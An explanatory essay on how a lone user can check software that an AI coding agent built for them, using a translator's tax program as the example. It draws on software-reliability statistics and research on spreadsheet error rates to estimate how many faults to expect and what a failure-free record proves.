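# Checking software that an AI agent built for one person

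## What one-off agent-built software is

One-off agent-built software is software that an AI agent writes for one person, to meet one need, and that nobody else runs. An agent is an AI model that writes, runs and changes code by itself to carry out a request. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary chatbots, which mostly answer questions. Agents can also inspect files, run commands, and create or modify things. Someone who wants a medication log, a tax calculator or a script that renames a folder of photographs describes it in plain language and often has a working program the same afternoon.

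"One-off" means that a program has one user. It may run every morning for years, but nobody else depends on it, so nobody else is there to notice when it goes wrong.

People made software for themselves long before agents existed. Researchers call this end-user programming. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines it by purpose, as making a program to get its result, mainly for personal use. Its examples include a teacher's spreadsheet of test scores and a photographer's script that applies the same filters to a hundred pictures. On this definition, an accountant is an end-user programmer when tracking a family loan at home, but not when maintaining the tax workbook that the whole office shares. A professional developer writing a private helper script also counts. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for someone who makes a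 program or spreadsheet for their own work and is not a professional developer. The narrow sense is more useful for questions of checking, because a professional developer can at least read their own script.

Vibe coding is making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by running it, while reading little or none of the code. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) add in *From Prompting to Verification* that when something goes wrong, vibe coders tend to prompt again instead of debugging systematically. Using an agent this way is optional, but a user who cannot read code has no obvious alternative.

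### A translator's tax program

A self-employed translator asks an agent for a program that reads the monthly export from the bank, a file with one line per transaction. The program should sort the entries into income and expenses and calculate how much to put aside for tax.

The request fits in two sentences, but the program has to get many separate rules right. It must count a payment from a translation agency as income, but not a transfer from the translator's own savings account. It must treat a refund from a software company as a reduction in expenses rather than as income. It must count a train ticket to a client's office as a business expense, but not a train ticket to a wedding, although the two lines look the same in the export. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 40 such rules, though a real program of this kind might need fifteen or a hundred.

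Suppose the agent got one rule wrong, and the program treats every incoming transfer as income. That mistake is a fault. It is in the program from the first day, but in most months it has no effect because the translator moves no money out of savings. In March, the translator moves €2,000 out of savings to pay for a new computer. The program counts the €2,000 as income and, at a set-aside rate of 30%, calculates a set-aside amount that is €600 too high. Producing that wrong amount is a failure. A fault can cause a failure every month or never cause one, depending on the data the program processes.

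Some failures are obvious. *The age of personalized software* describes how the developer Saffron used an agent to rebuild the window for choosing which screen to share on a video call. The AI models introduced a fault that crashed the program whenever it closed. Saffron saw the crash, traced it with the agent's help and fixed it. The translator, by contrast, sees no crash, only a plausible but wrong number in the usual place. This is a silent error, a wrong result that the user does not notice because it looks normal. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey of people who vibe code, the typical respondent at every level of experience agreed that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly.

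Saving €600 too much does little harm. But if the software had instead mistaken a €2,000 agency payment for a transfer from savings, the translator would be €600 short when the tax bill arrived.

### Who makes these programs, and what for

Published figures measure related things, such as users of coding agents or conversations that produce code, rather than one-off programs. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, found that 11% had used AI to assist in coding and another 25% would consider it. The 11% includes professional programmers and students, so the share who have had an AI agent build them a one-off program is probably lower.

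Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. They found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Yet among people with personal accounts who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, of whom about 20% are knowledge workers rather than developers. That is roughly a million people, though many of them want reports rather than programs. OpenAI's summary of the Johnston study also reports a 137-fold rise in non-developers with individual accounts since August 2025, which may mostly reflect how few there were then.

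Counts of this kind probably miss many makers of one-off programs, because an ordinary chatbot can write a script too. Of the 54 non-developers in Fawzy and colleagues' survey, all of whom vibe code, 78% used ChatGPT to do it, 6% used Claude and 2% used Cursor, a dedicated coding tool. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its Economic Index that about a sixth of conversations with Claude, excluding those in its coding agent Claude Code, produced code or technical work such as apps and scripts. Some of those scripts will have had more than one user. The practice looks like a minority habit that is growing quickly, but the evidence does not support a much more precise claim.

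What people make is better documented. Fawzy and colleagues recruited 162 vibe coders through an online panel, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Among the non-developers, 59% had made creative or hobby projects, 52% small scripts or automations, and 31.5% tools for data analysis. Only 17% had made something for production use at work. In the blog post *Personal Software*, leerob, a new father, describes wanting to track a baby's sleep and feeding without the user profiles and badges of a commercial app. In Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal*, a self-described non-technical journalist describes making a to-do list with a superhero theme.

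A fault in a superhero to-do list hardly matters, but some uses are more serious. Johnston and colleagues list financial activities among the personal uses of Codex. People also often discuss tax with Claude. According to Anthropic, tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses two examples to show how it classifies users. One is a lawyer whose script flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts. The other is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce.

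These programs also tend to stay in use. The television station KRDO's article *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming background* reports a survey of 818 US workers who had built tools for work with AI. Of the third who had no programming background, 54% said that most or all of their tools were still running. Zapier, which sells automation software, commissioned the survey, and the data are unweighted. More than half of these untrained builders were also making things for customers or the public, so the survey is weak evidence about one-off programs in particular. It does count against the idea that people use such tools once and throw them away.

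### The spreadsheet as precedent

The spreadsheet is the closest well-studied parallel to the translator's program. Burnett and Scaffidi's *End-User Development* calls spreadsheets the first major environment for this kind of programming, starting with VisiCalc at the end of the 1970s. It counts formulas as programs because they take the values of other cells as inputs and compute an output. Meiklejohn's *Software for One* (2026) likewise says that someone who writes Excel budget formulas tying income and expenses to a remaining balance is programming, even if they never call it that. Many people were programming this way well before AI. Ko and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas or queries.

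The likeness is mostly in how the software is made. One person builds it, usually for their own use, without writing a specification, meaning a statement of what the program should do that someone could check it against. Burnett and Scaffidi explain that some end users work in their field every day and feel they already know what they need, so they see no reason to document it. Others start without knowing and expect the requirements to become clear along the way. The translator belongs to the first group and could say which payments count as income, but has never written it down. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an exception, the maker of a Romanian app for managing school trips, who wrote a specification as part of the work. That may be because the app was also for colleagues.

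People do little testing in either case. Ko and colleagues picture code that its maker never meant to share as untested, hacked together and full of bugs that nobody has triggered yet. For AI-built programs, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, found people skipping tests, trusting the output uncritically and handing the checking back to the AI. Survey respondents report more care. Fawzy and colleagues' typical respondent agreed with "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it", but agreed just as much with usually running the code once to see if it works. Many of them may consider running it once a careful check. The only respondents who admitted to never checking were non-developers.

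People act on the results. Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one spreadsheet formula. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often spreadsheets are wrong, but there is no record that long for programs that agents build.

Agent-built programs differ from spreadsheets in ways that affect how far the spreadsheet evidence applies, and the largest difference is probably who writes the logic. The translator would have typed every formula in a spreadsheet, but with an agent they decide only that there should be a program and roughly what it should do, and the agent decides most of the rest. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as what code to write). An AI model classified the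 decisions, so the percentages are approximate. The agent will decide many of the translator's 40 rules because the translator never mentions them. Someone typing formulas would eventually have to decide how to treat savings transfers, and would know they had made that decision even if they got it wrong.

The user also rarely sees the code. In a spreadsheet, clicking on a result shows its formula, but the agent's code sits in files written in a language that the user may not read. Burnett and Scaffidi noted that users of a 2005 system that turned English descriptions into Python had to be fluent in both languages to review the result. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, 46% of non-developers never coded without AI. The typical non-developer agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they cannot understand the AI's code, while the typical professional disagreed. However, an agent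 will explain its program or write tests for it on request, so a user who cannot read the code may still be able to check it.

A wrong number in a spreadsheet usually does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent-built program can rename or delete files, log in to accounts and send things over the web before anyone checks it. The difference is one of degree, because spreadsheets with macros (small recorded or written scripts) could already do some of this.

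Agents also let people attempt bigger programs than they would have built by hand. Johnston and colleagues estimate that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. A large share of those users are developers, but the translator has the same tool and no particular reason to make only small requests.

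### The order of checking

Someone who builds their own tax software takes on the checking that a buyer pays the vendor to do. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), which is about organisations that build software instead of buying it, divides the cost of building into parts. These include the costs of writing, verifying and maintaining the program, and the expected cost of its failures. Agents can make the writing much cheaper, but Malo and colleagues leave open whether agents also reduce the other costs.

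Checking a program like the translator's has eight steps. The first four come before any close look at the program, because they determine how much checking to do.

1. Ask what other users would have found, since their reports will never arrive.
2. Estimate how many faults to expect before any checking: of the 40 rules, how many are likely to be wrong?
3. Discount the feeling that the program works.
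4. Work out what an error could cost, and limit the damage in advance, for example by giving the program the bank's export file but no access to the account.
5. Write down what the program should do, and test it against reference answers, which are results known to be right from a source other than the program.
6. Read the program, or the agent's explanation of it.
7. Bring in a second agent, a second version built separately, or a mathematical proof.
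8. Run the program alongside the old method for a while, check it again after every change, and check it once more before anybody else starts to use it.

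## What many users find that one user cannot

Suppose the translator had bought a commercial tax program that 10,000 other freelancers already use. Many of them would have moved money out of savings before the translator did, and if the program counted those transfers as income, one of them would probably have noticed the odd total and complained. The vendor would have fixed the rule, and the translator would have received the fix in an ordinary update without ever hearing of the fault. A program with one user has no other users to find its faults, and the translator can make up for only some of that loss.

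### How a user base finds faults

The simplest thing users contribute is running time, which they provide just by using the software. More use gives a fault more chances to cause a failure. Vendors test before release, but *Research Report*, a modelling study of errors that appear only after release, suggests that vendors would probably have to test for more than half of a system's useful life to find even a third of its errors.

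Many users also provide variety. *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, points out that users select which parts of a program run and supply the input that triggers a mistake. One freelancer earns in dollars, another refunds a client who was charged twice, and a third has a client with the word "savings" in its name. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) studied the faults that a large operating system showed in its first two years after release, and found that the mix of circumstances triggering them changed over time. The translator's program processes only the translator's data, so a fault in handling dollars does no harm until the translator has a client who pays in dollars.

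Some users can also check the results against what they know from elsewhere. Ten thousand freelancers using a tax program will include a few former accountants and many people who worked out last year's tax by hand. This matters most for silent errors, which users are unlikely to notice unless they have a separate reason to expect a different number.

A well-known spreadsheet error came to light this way. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figures. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their working spreadsheet, in which an averaging formula stopped five rows too soon and left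 out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published the finding in 2013 and put the correct average at 2.2%. Most of the difference came from disputed choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries. The formula error accounted for about 0.3 percentage points, and Reinhart and Rogoff conceded it.

Readers missed the mistake for three years because the published number looked like any other. Finding it required someone who had done the calculation separately and had the file. Nobody will recalculate the translator's tax or ask to see the program unless the translator arranges it.

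Users then have to report what they find, and many do not bother. Even a huge user base is slow to find and report problems. Shape of Code analysed fixes to 53 releases of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. On average, only 42% of the fixes made after a release came in its first 200 days.

Finally, everyone receives the fix, including people who never encountered the fault. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, modelled this for aircraft software. Suppose each failure gives engineers a 10% chance of diagnosing the fault and repairing it correctly. If the whole fleet is grounded during each attempt, the fault will cause ten failures on average before it is fixed, however large the fleet. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, Bishop's example gives at most 21 failures.

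Bishop did not apply the model to the translator, but if we do, ten failures among 10,000 users would affect about one user in a thousand, while a lone user would experience all ten. Silent errors are worse still, because nobody repairs a fault they haven't noticed. The chance of a repair after each failure is then close to zero, so the failures continue for as long as the program is in use.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

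In a 1984 study, E. N. Adams of IBM asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them any trouble. Adams examined how often each known fault in large IBM systems caused a problem, and found that many did so only about once in 5,000 years of use. Faults this rare can still be found because a few thousand installations running for a year or two add up to the same amount of use.

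Accounts differ on how many of the faults were this rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites Adams for a share of about one third. Littlewood's slides for a 2005 conference talk, *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, put it at more than 60%. The figure used here is one third, because the 1993 paper is a journal article and so the better source. The arguments below would work with either figure.

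Because use adds up across people, it is convenient to count it in user-years. A user-year is one person using a program for one year, or the equivalent spread over several people. Suppose a fault causes a failure once every *m* years on average for a single user. In *T* user-years the expected number of failures is *T*/*m*, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

where e is about 2.718. For a 10-year fault and one user, a year of use gives 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Ten thousand users get through about 192 user-years in a single week, so between them they can expect about 19 failures, the first of them within nine hours or so.

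| Average interval between failures for one user | Chance that one user meets the fault within a year | Expected failures per week among 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | over 99.99% | 2,300 |
| 1 year | 63% | 190 |
| 10 years | 10% | 19 |
| 100 years | 1% | 2 |
| 5,000 years | 0.02% | 0.04 (two a year) |

A vendor with many users can learn of a fault even if most of the people who encounter it don't report it. If only one in a hundred of the people who encountered the 10-year fault reported it, the vendor would still receive about ten reports a year.

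The formula assumes that failures occur at random, at a steady average rate. Shape of Code tested this by running a million inputs through a program of about 500 lines that a coding agent had written in Rust. If the assumption held exactly, a curve fitted to the gaps between wrong outputs would have an exponent of 1, and the fitted value was 1.07. A model with two groups of inputs fit the data better, with a small group producing wrong outputs about five times as often as the rest. So failures cluster somewhat, but the formula is good enough for rough estimates.

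A bigger problem is that *m* is usually an average over many different users. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years across IBM's customers might appear every month for one customer with an unusual set-up. If almost no freelancers kept their savings at the same bank as their business account, the savings fault would look extremely rare in a commercial program, even though it would happen every time for the translator.

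With that reservation, the table is also reassuring for a lone user. A program with a hundred 5,000-year faults would fail for its one user about once in 50 years. Littlewood notes that the IBM systems in Adams's study contained many thousands of such faults and still worked acceptably. The time between failures of Windows likewise rose from about 300 hours to about 3,000 while the software grew larger and, presumably, acquired more faults. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) summarises Adams's result as showing that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. A vendor with a million users has to care about a 5,000-year fault because it will cause 200 failures a year, but the translator can mostly ignore it unless a single failure would be disastrous.

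The remaining faults are frequent or silent. Frequent faults that are easy to see, such as a crash every time the program closes, are annoying until the user asks the agent to fix them. Frequent silent faults are the worst kind, because they do the same damage repeatedly. If the translator moves money out of savings twice a year on average, the savings fault has an 86% chance of producing at least one wrong figure within a year. The formula gives only the chance that the failure happens, and the chance that the translator notices it may be far smaller. Even a rare silent fault can matter if the program carries its results forward, because one wrong entry in a running total makes every later total wrong.

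The translator only needs to identify the situations that will turn up in their own bank exports over the next few years and in which a wrong result would look normal, not everything that 10,000 freelancers would have found. These situations include transfers between the translator's own accounts, refunds, a client who pays two invoices in one transfer, and a December invoice paid in January.

### What a clean record proves

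After a year without any visible trouble, it is tempting to conclude that the program works. Statistics can say how far the record supports that. Let *p* be the chance that a single run gives a wrong result. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, tabulates the same rule for safety engineers. To claim with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need 3,000 uses without a failure. For 99% confidence they need 4,600.

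For a program that runs once a week, a clean year gives 52 runs and a bound of almost 6% on the failure rate. That is weak evidence, since a 6% failure rate means about three wrong weeks a year. The translator's program runs once a month, so after twelve clean runs the bound is still 22% (with so few runs, the exact calculation comes out a little below 3/*n*). Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, which is nearly six years of weekly use or 25 years of monthly use. Ten thousand people running the same program weekly would complete 300 runs in the first hour or so of a working week.

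Even these bounds hold only under conditions that Ladkin spells out, and a lone user will find two of them hard to meet. One is perfect detection, which means that somebody must have noticed every failure. If the translator would notice only half of the wrong results, the bound after 52 clean runs doubles to about 11%. If they would notice only one in ten, it rises to 56%, and the clean year is very weak evidence. If all the wrong results look normal, the record provides no evidence that the software works.

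The other condition is that future inputs resemble past ones. Ladkin means this strictly, and gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of input values. The operating history given to a buyer will usually not include that combination. If the buyer's own data occasionally produce it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the history perfectly. For the translator, the equivalent might be the bank adding a column to its export file. Shape of Code shows the same sensitivity in agent-written programs, three of which failed at different rates when the random test inputs came from a different distribution.

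Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They show that an observer who has no prior opinion about how often a program fails, and who watches it run for some period without a failure, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. In general, after a failure-free period *t*₀, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without a failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After twelve months without a failure, the chance is 50% for the next twelve months and 12/13, or 92%, for the next month alone.

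Littlewood and Strigini used this to show that no feasible amount of testing could support the requirements for some aircraft systems, which allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before expecting another billion. Any further confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one example, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure must more or less believe it will run that long before the test begins.

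Fixing faults as they appear helps less than one might hope. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system under test, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later fixes remove faults that cause fewer failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. A user who asks the agent for a small improvement every month therefore cannot simply add up the months without failures as evidence that the current version is reliable.

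A tax program can be far less reliable than an aircraft. One visible mistake every few years might be tolerable, and a few years of use can provide real evidence about a target that modest. For the translator, noticing a mistake is probably harder than using the program for long enough. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, came to a related view when they returned to their paper after twenty years. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, they wrote, so doubts about whether the test could recognise a wrong answer had become more important. An agent can likewise run the translator's program on thousands of invented bank exports in an afternoon, but somebody still has to know the right totals. Running the old method in parallel helps because it supplies a second figure to compare.

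### Shared libraries and shared models

A one-off program arguably has more than one user, because agents seldom write everything from scratch. The translator's program probably uses libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, to read the export file, interpret the dates and add up the amounts. If millions of programs use the same libraries, many people have already tested a large part of the translator's program by using it.

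A popular library is much less likely to add up a column incorrectly than code an agent has just written. But no library contains the 40 rules about what counts as income, and the agent also has to connect the libraries correctly. It might read 03/04 as the third of April when the bank means the fourth of March, or take the comma in "1.250,00" for a thousands separator. Either mistake would make the answer wrong even if every library worked as documented.

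Engineers sometimes work out the reliability of a whole machine from the reliability of its parts. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this has obvious limits for software. The calculation relies on a model of how the parts fit together, which engineers often take from the design itself, so it leaves out mistakes such as a missing requirement. They had safety-critical systems in mind, so applying the warning to an agent that calls libraries is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Parts can also depend on things that nobody has listed. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured assessors that it did not rely on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

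The other objection is that thousands of freelancers may ask the same AI model for much the same tax program. If the model tends to make the same mistakes each time, their programs are in some sense copies of one product, and the freelancers could in principle pool their reports of failures. Someone who found that their program counts savings transfers as income could then warn everyone else.

There is some evidence that different agents make the same mistakes. Shape of Code analysed an experiment in which coding agents wrote programs from a single specification and researchers ran each program on the same million inputs. Of 59 programs, 14 produced exactly 421 wrong outputs, including one that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote in Rust and one that OpenAI's Codex wrote in Pascal. On each of five further sets of inputs, those two programs' counts of wrong outputs differed by at most two, which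 suggests that their mistakes are nearly the same. Nobody had yet traced the mistakes in the code. If agents do repeat each other's mistakes, pooling what users find would be more useful, but a second agent would be less likely to catch the first one's errors.

Those agents, however, all worked from the same detailed specification. Freelancers describe their needs in different words, have different banks and live under different tax rules, and the agent fills the gaps in their descriptions differently each time. Someone pooling their reports would have to judge which programs are similar enough that a failure in one is evidence about another. Littlewood and Strigini encountered this problem with software from the same development process, and found that no convincing measure of similarity existed.

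Even if the programs were perfectly similar, a good record with the same agent would be weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A translator whose agent has built ten sound programs should therefore still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsound. This assumes that the translator could tell that the first ten were sound.

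Someone would also have to do the pooling, and the rest of this argument is inference. The companies that run the agents are best placed to do it, because their users come back to complain when a program goes wrong. They could look for patterns in those complaints and train the next model to avoid the mistake. They would learn most about visible failures, though a few expert users would catch silent ones too, much as they do for commercial software. But the companies could not easily fix the programs already written. An update to a commercial tax program replaces the faulty rule for all 10,000 users, while an improved model changes only the programs it writes from then on. The translator's existing program would go on counting savings transfers as income until somebody told the translator to have it checked.

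## How many errors to expect before any checking

The savings fault in the translator's program is invented. The chance that a real program like it contains a fault depends on how often its builder gets a rule wrong. No published study appears to have measured this for agents writing personal programs, so the figures for people building spreadsheets are the natural starting point.

Researchers usually measure the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that are wrong (some studies count other cells too). They use "error" to mean a fault in the spreadsheet. Much of the evidence comes from reviews by Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), he argues for counting each error once, in the cell where it occurs, even if the builder copies the formula or other cells depend on it. Under this rule,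 the savings fault counts as one error, however many transfers it affects.

### Experiments with known answers

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people to build a spreadsheet that solves a word problem. The researchers know the right answer, so they can find every error, while an auditor of an office spreadsheet can't be sure of finding them all. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, pooled experiments in which 998 people built 1,170 spreadsheets. Although most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, 51% contained at least one error.

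The share of people who produced a wrong spreadsheet ranged from 24% to 86%, depending on the task and on who was doing it. One task, about building two walls, was deliberately easy and needed almost no specialist knowledge, yet people still got about 1% to 2% of cells wrong. Among 102 undergraduates, 35% produced a wrong spreadsheet, as did 35% of 26 business students with little experience and 24% of 17 business students with at least 250 hours of experience. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few experienced students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experienced students' cell error rate was about half that of the others.

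Working with other people seems to help more. On another task, 86% of people who worked alone made at least one error, compared with 27% of groups of three. There were only 15 groups, but the gap is large.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives a higher average, with errors in 3.9% of cells, from 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone. The difference is not surprising, because these studies covered a variety of tasks and the lower rate came from an easy one.

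### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Auditors have also checked spreadsheets that organisations were using. Panko lists four such audits from 1997 to 2000, in which the auditors found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. The accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG checked 45 of the 54. Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted only major errors.

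Two older audits found errors in much smaller shares of spreadsheets, 21% of 19 and 11% of 273. Panko attributes this to most of the older auditors using methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors. The larger audit covered a subject close to the translator's. British tax officials examined the tax returns of 273 small businesses and recorded only errors that meant the business owed more tax, not those that made it overpay. The true share with errors must therefore have been above 11%, though nobody knows by how much.

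The 91% may be too high for ordinary spreadsheets, because organisations do not choose spreadsheets for audit at random. If an organisation pays an accounting firm to check a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is probably large or important, or the organisation already suspects a problem.

A team at Dartmouth College made a more careful count. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), they noted that earlier auditors had given few details of how they worked, and they developed and tested their own procedure. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells across 50 spreadsheets in real use, depending on the definition of an error. The rate varied widely between spreadsheets.

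Spreadsheet error rates can differ widely, even within one firm. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) cites an audit of three large workbooks at an industrial firm, which found cell error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. The highest rate is more than 80 times the lowest, so an average is a poor guide to any one of these workbooks.

### The dispute over the rates

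Powell and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn all this into a reliable average. They accept that spreadsheet errors are common but object to the numbers people quote, particularly the claim, which had become widely accepted, that about 5% of cells contain errors.

Some researchers are wary of laboratory studies because the spreadsheets in them are small, built quickly by one person, and hardly used afterwards. Company spreadsheets are typically large, and teams develop them over long periods and use them repeatedly. This objection is weaker for one-off programs. The translator's program is closer to the laboratory spreadsheets in that it is small, was made quickly, and was requested by one person. But the translator will use it for years, and cares more about the answer than a student doing an exercise does.

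Another problem is that some laboratory error rates include mistakes that people corrected straight away. In three experiments, researchers watched people enter formulas and counted every mistake as it happened, finding errors in 11% to 21% of cells. These figures are therefore unsuitable as estimates for a completed spreadsheet.

Definitions of an error cause at least as much trouble. In the three workbooks from the industrial firm, the auditors marked 1,832 cells as errors, but only 241 were quantitative errors, which produce wrong numbers. Most of the others were risky practices, such as typing a tax rate into a formula where somebody may later forget to update it. Counting only quantitative errors lowers the average rate for the three workbooks from 3% to 0.4%. KPMG reported major errors in 91% of its spreadsheets, whereas professional auditors whom Panko interviewed in 2003 thought that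 about 5% of spreadsheets had serious ones. "Major" and "serious" probably did not mean the same thing. Even with a definition, Powell and colleagues found many borderline cells on which careful researchers could disagree.

Their sharpest criticism is of the 5% figure itself. Panko calculated an average cell error rate of 5.2% from audits of 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of the 43 were financial models from one consultancy, where auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of the formulas. The consultancy did not say how many of these issues were errors. The auditors also checked first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without those 30 models, the other 13 spreadsheets average about 1.3%, within the range that Powell and colleagues found in their own 50.

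Panko's best answer to such doubts is that different methods agree. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) accepts that every method has weaknesses, but considers it reasonable to have confidence in the result when experiments, audits and research on other kinds of mental work all give similar rates. The most relevant comparison here is with programming. Panko cites four large collections of code inspections in industry, one covering 2.5 million lines at AT&T, in which between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines contained an error. If professional programmers get 2% to 4% of lines wrong, it would be odd if people building spreadsheets got only 0.1% of formulas wrong.

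Panko can also point out that audits miss errors that experiments with a known answer would catch. Lone inspectors in experiments miss about half of the errors. If the auditors of the 50 spreadsheets also missed half, the true rates would be 1.6% to 3.6%.

Studies using different methods find similar error rates, which is good evidence that people get a few formulas in every hundred wrong. The results still vary too much to settle whether the rate is 1% or 4%. Powell and colleagues are therefore right that no precise average exists, and Panko is right that the average would have to be very different to change the practical conclusion. For hand-made work, most of the evidence falls between 1% and 5%, and 2% is a fair figure for rough calculations.

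### From one rule to forty

Even a 2% error rate can be harmful, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of formulas. When 5% of formulas are wrong, the chance that a whole spreadsheet contains an error is usually much higher than 20%. Panko notes that many people guess 15% or 20%.

Let *e* be the chance that the builder gets any one rule wrong, and *N* the number of rules. Each rule is right with probability 1 − *e*, and all *N* are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore

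1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

For the translator's 40 rules, this gives 33% at *e* = 1%, 55% at 2% and 87% at 5%. The table also covers smaller and larger programs and, for comparison, a much lower error rate. According to figures Panko cites, about 0.1% to 0.3% of the lines in professional software still contain errors after several stages of testing.

| Chance of getting one rule wrong | At least one error in 15 rules | In 40 rules | In 100 rules | Average number of errors in 40 rules |
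|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 14% | 33% | 63% | 0.4 |
| 2% | 26% | 55% | 87% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 54% | 87% | 99% | 2 |

*N* is the number of separate decisions. In a spreadsheet, these are the formulas the builder wrote, not counting copies. If the translator had written one formula for sorting a transaction and copied it down 500 rows, it would count once.

The formula fits the experiments reasonably well. At a cell error rate of 2%, it predicts that 40% of spreadsheets with 25 cells and 64% of those with 50 cells will contain an error. In the experiments, where most spreadsheets were between those sizes, 51% did.

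The 55% chance of at least one error assumes that getting one rule wrong doesn't change the builder's chance of getting another wrong. Real mistakes often come in groups. For example, if the translator owes tax on invoices when clients pay them, but the builder assumes the tax is due when the translator sends them, that one misunderstanding could make the rules for late payments, part payments, refunds and anything around New Year wrong. If the 40 rules instead fall into eight groups of five, and each group has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right, the chance of at least one error falls from 55% to 15%. The average number of wrong rules is still 0.8, but any program with an error has at least five wrong rules.

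The formula also uses the same *e* for every program, although the audits found that error rates vary widely. At the rates in the industrial firm's three workbooks, a set of 40 rules would have a 3%, 41% or 94% chance of containing an error. The average of these chances is 46%, but putting the average of the three rates into the formula gives 66%. When error rates vary between programs, the true share of faulty programs is always lower than the formula gives for the average *e*.

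Both departures from the assumption affect the estimate in the same direction, so for a given average error rate, 55% is more likely to be too high than too low. Neither changes the average number of errors, *N* times *e*, which does not depend on independence. At 2%, ten programs like the translator's would contain a total of eight wrong rules on average.

### Slips and misunderstandings

An overall error rate measured on one kind of builder is a poor guide to another kind, which may make fewer errors of some types and more of others. Panko and a colleague divided errors that produce wrong numbers into three types. Mechanical errors are slips such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. Logic errors are formulas that use the wrong method or express the right one incorrectly. Omission errors leave out something that should be in the model.

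In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. In the experiment with the walls, 44% were logic errors, 53% were omissions and only 3% were mechanical. In the wall problem, crews of two would work three eight-hour days, and almost all the omissions came from people who forgot to multiply by one of those numbers. Their memory failed, and having to keep several numbers from one sentence in mind made this worse.

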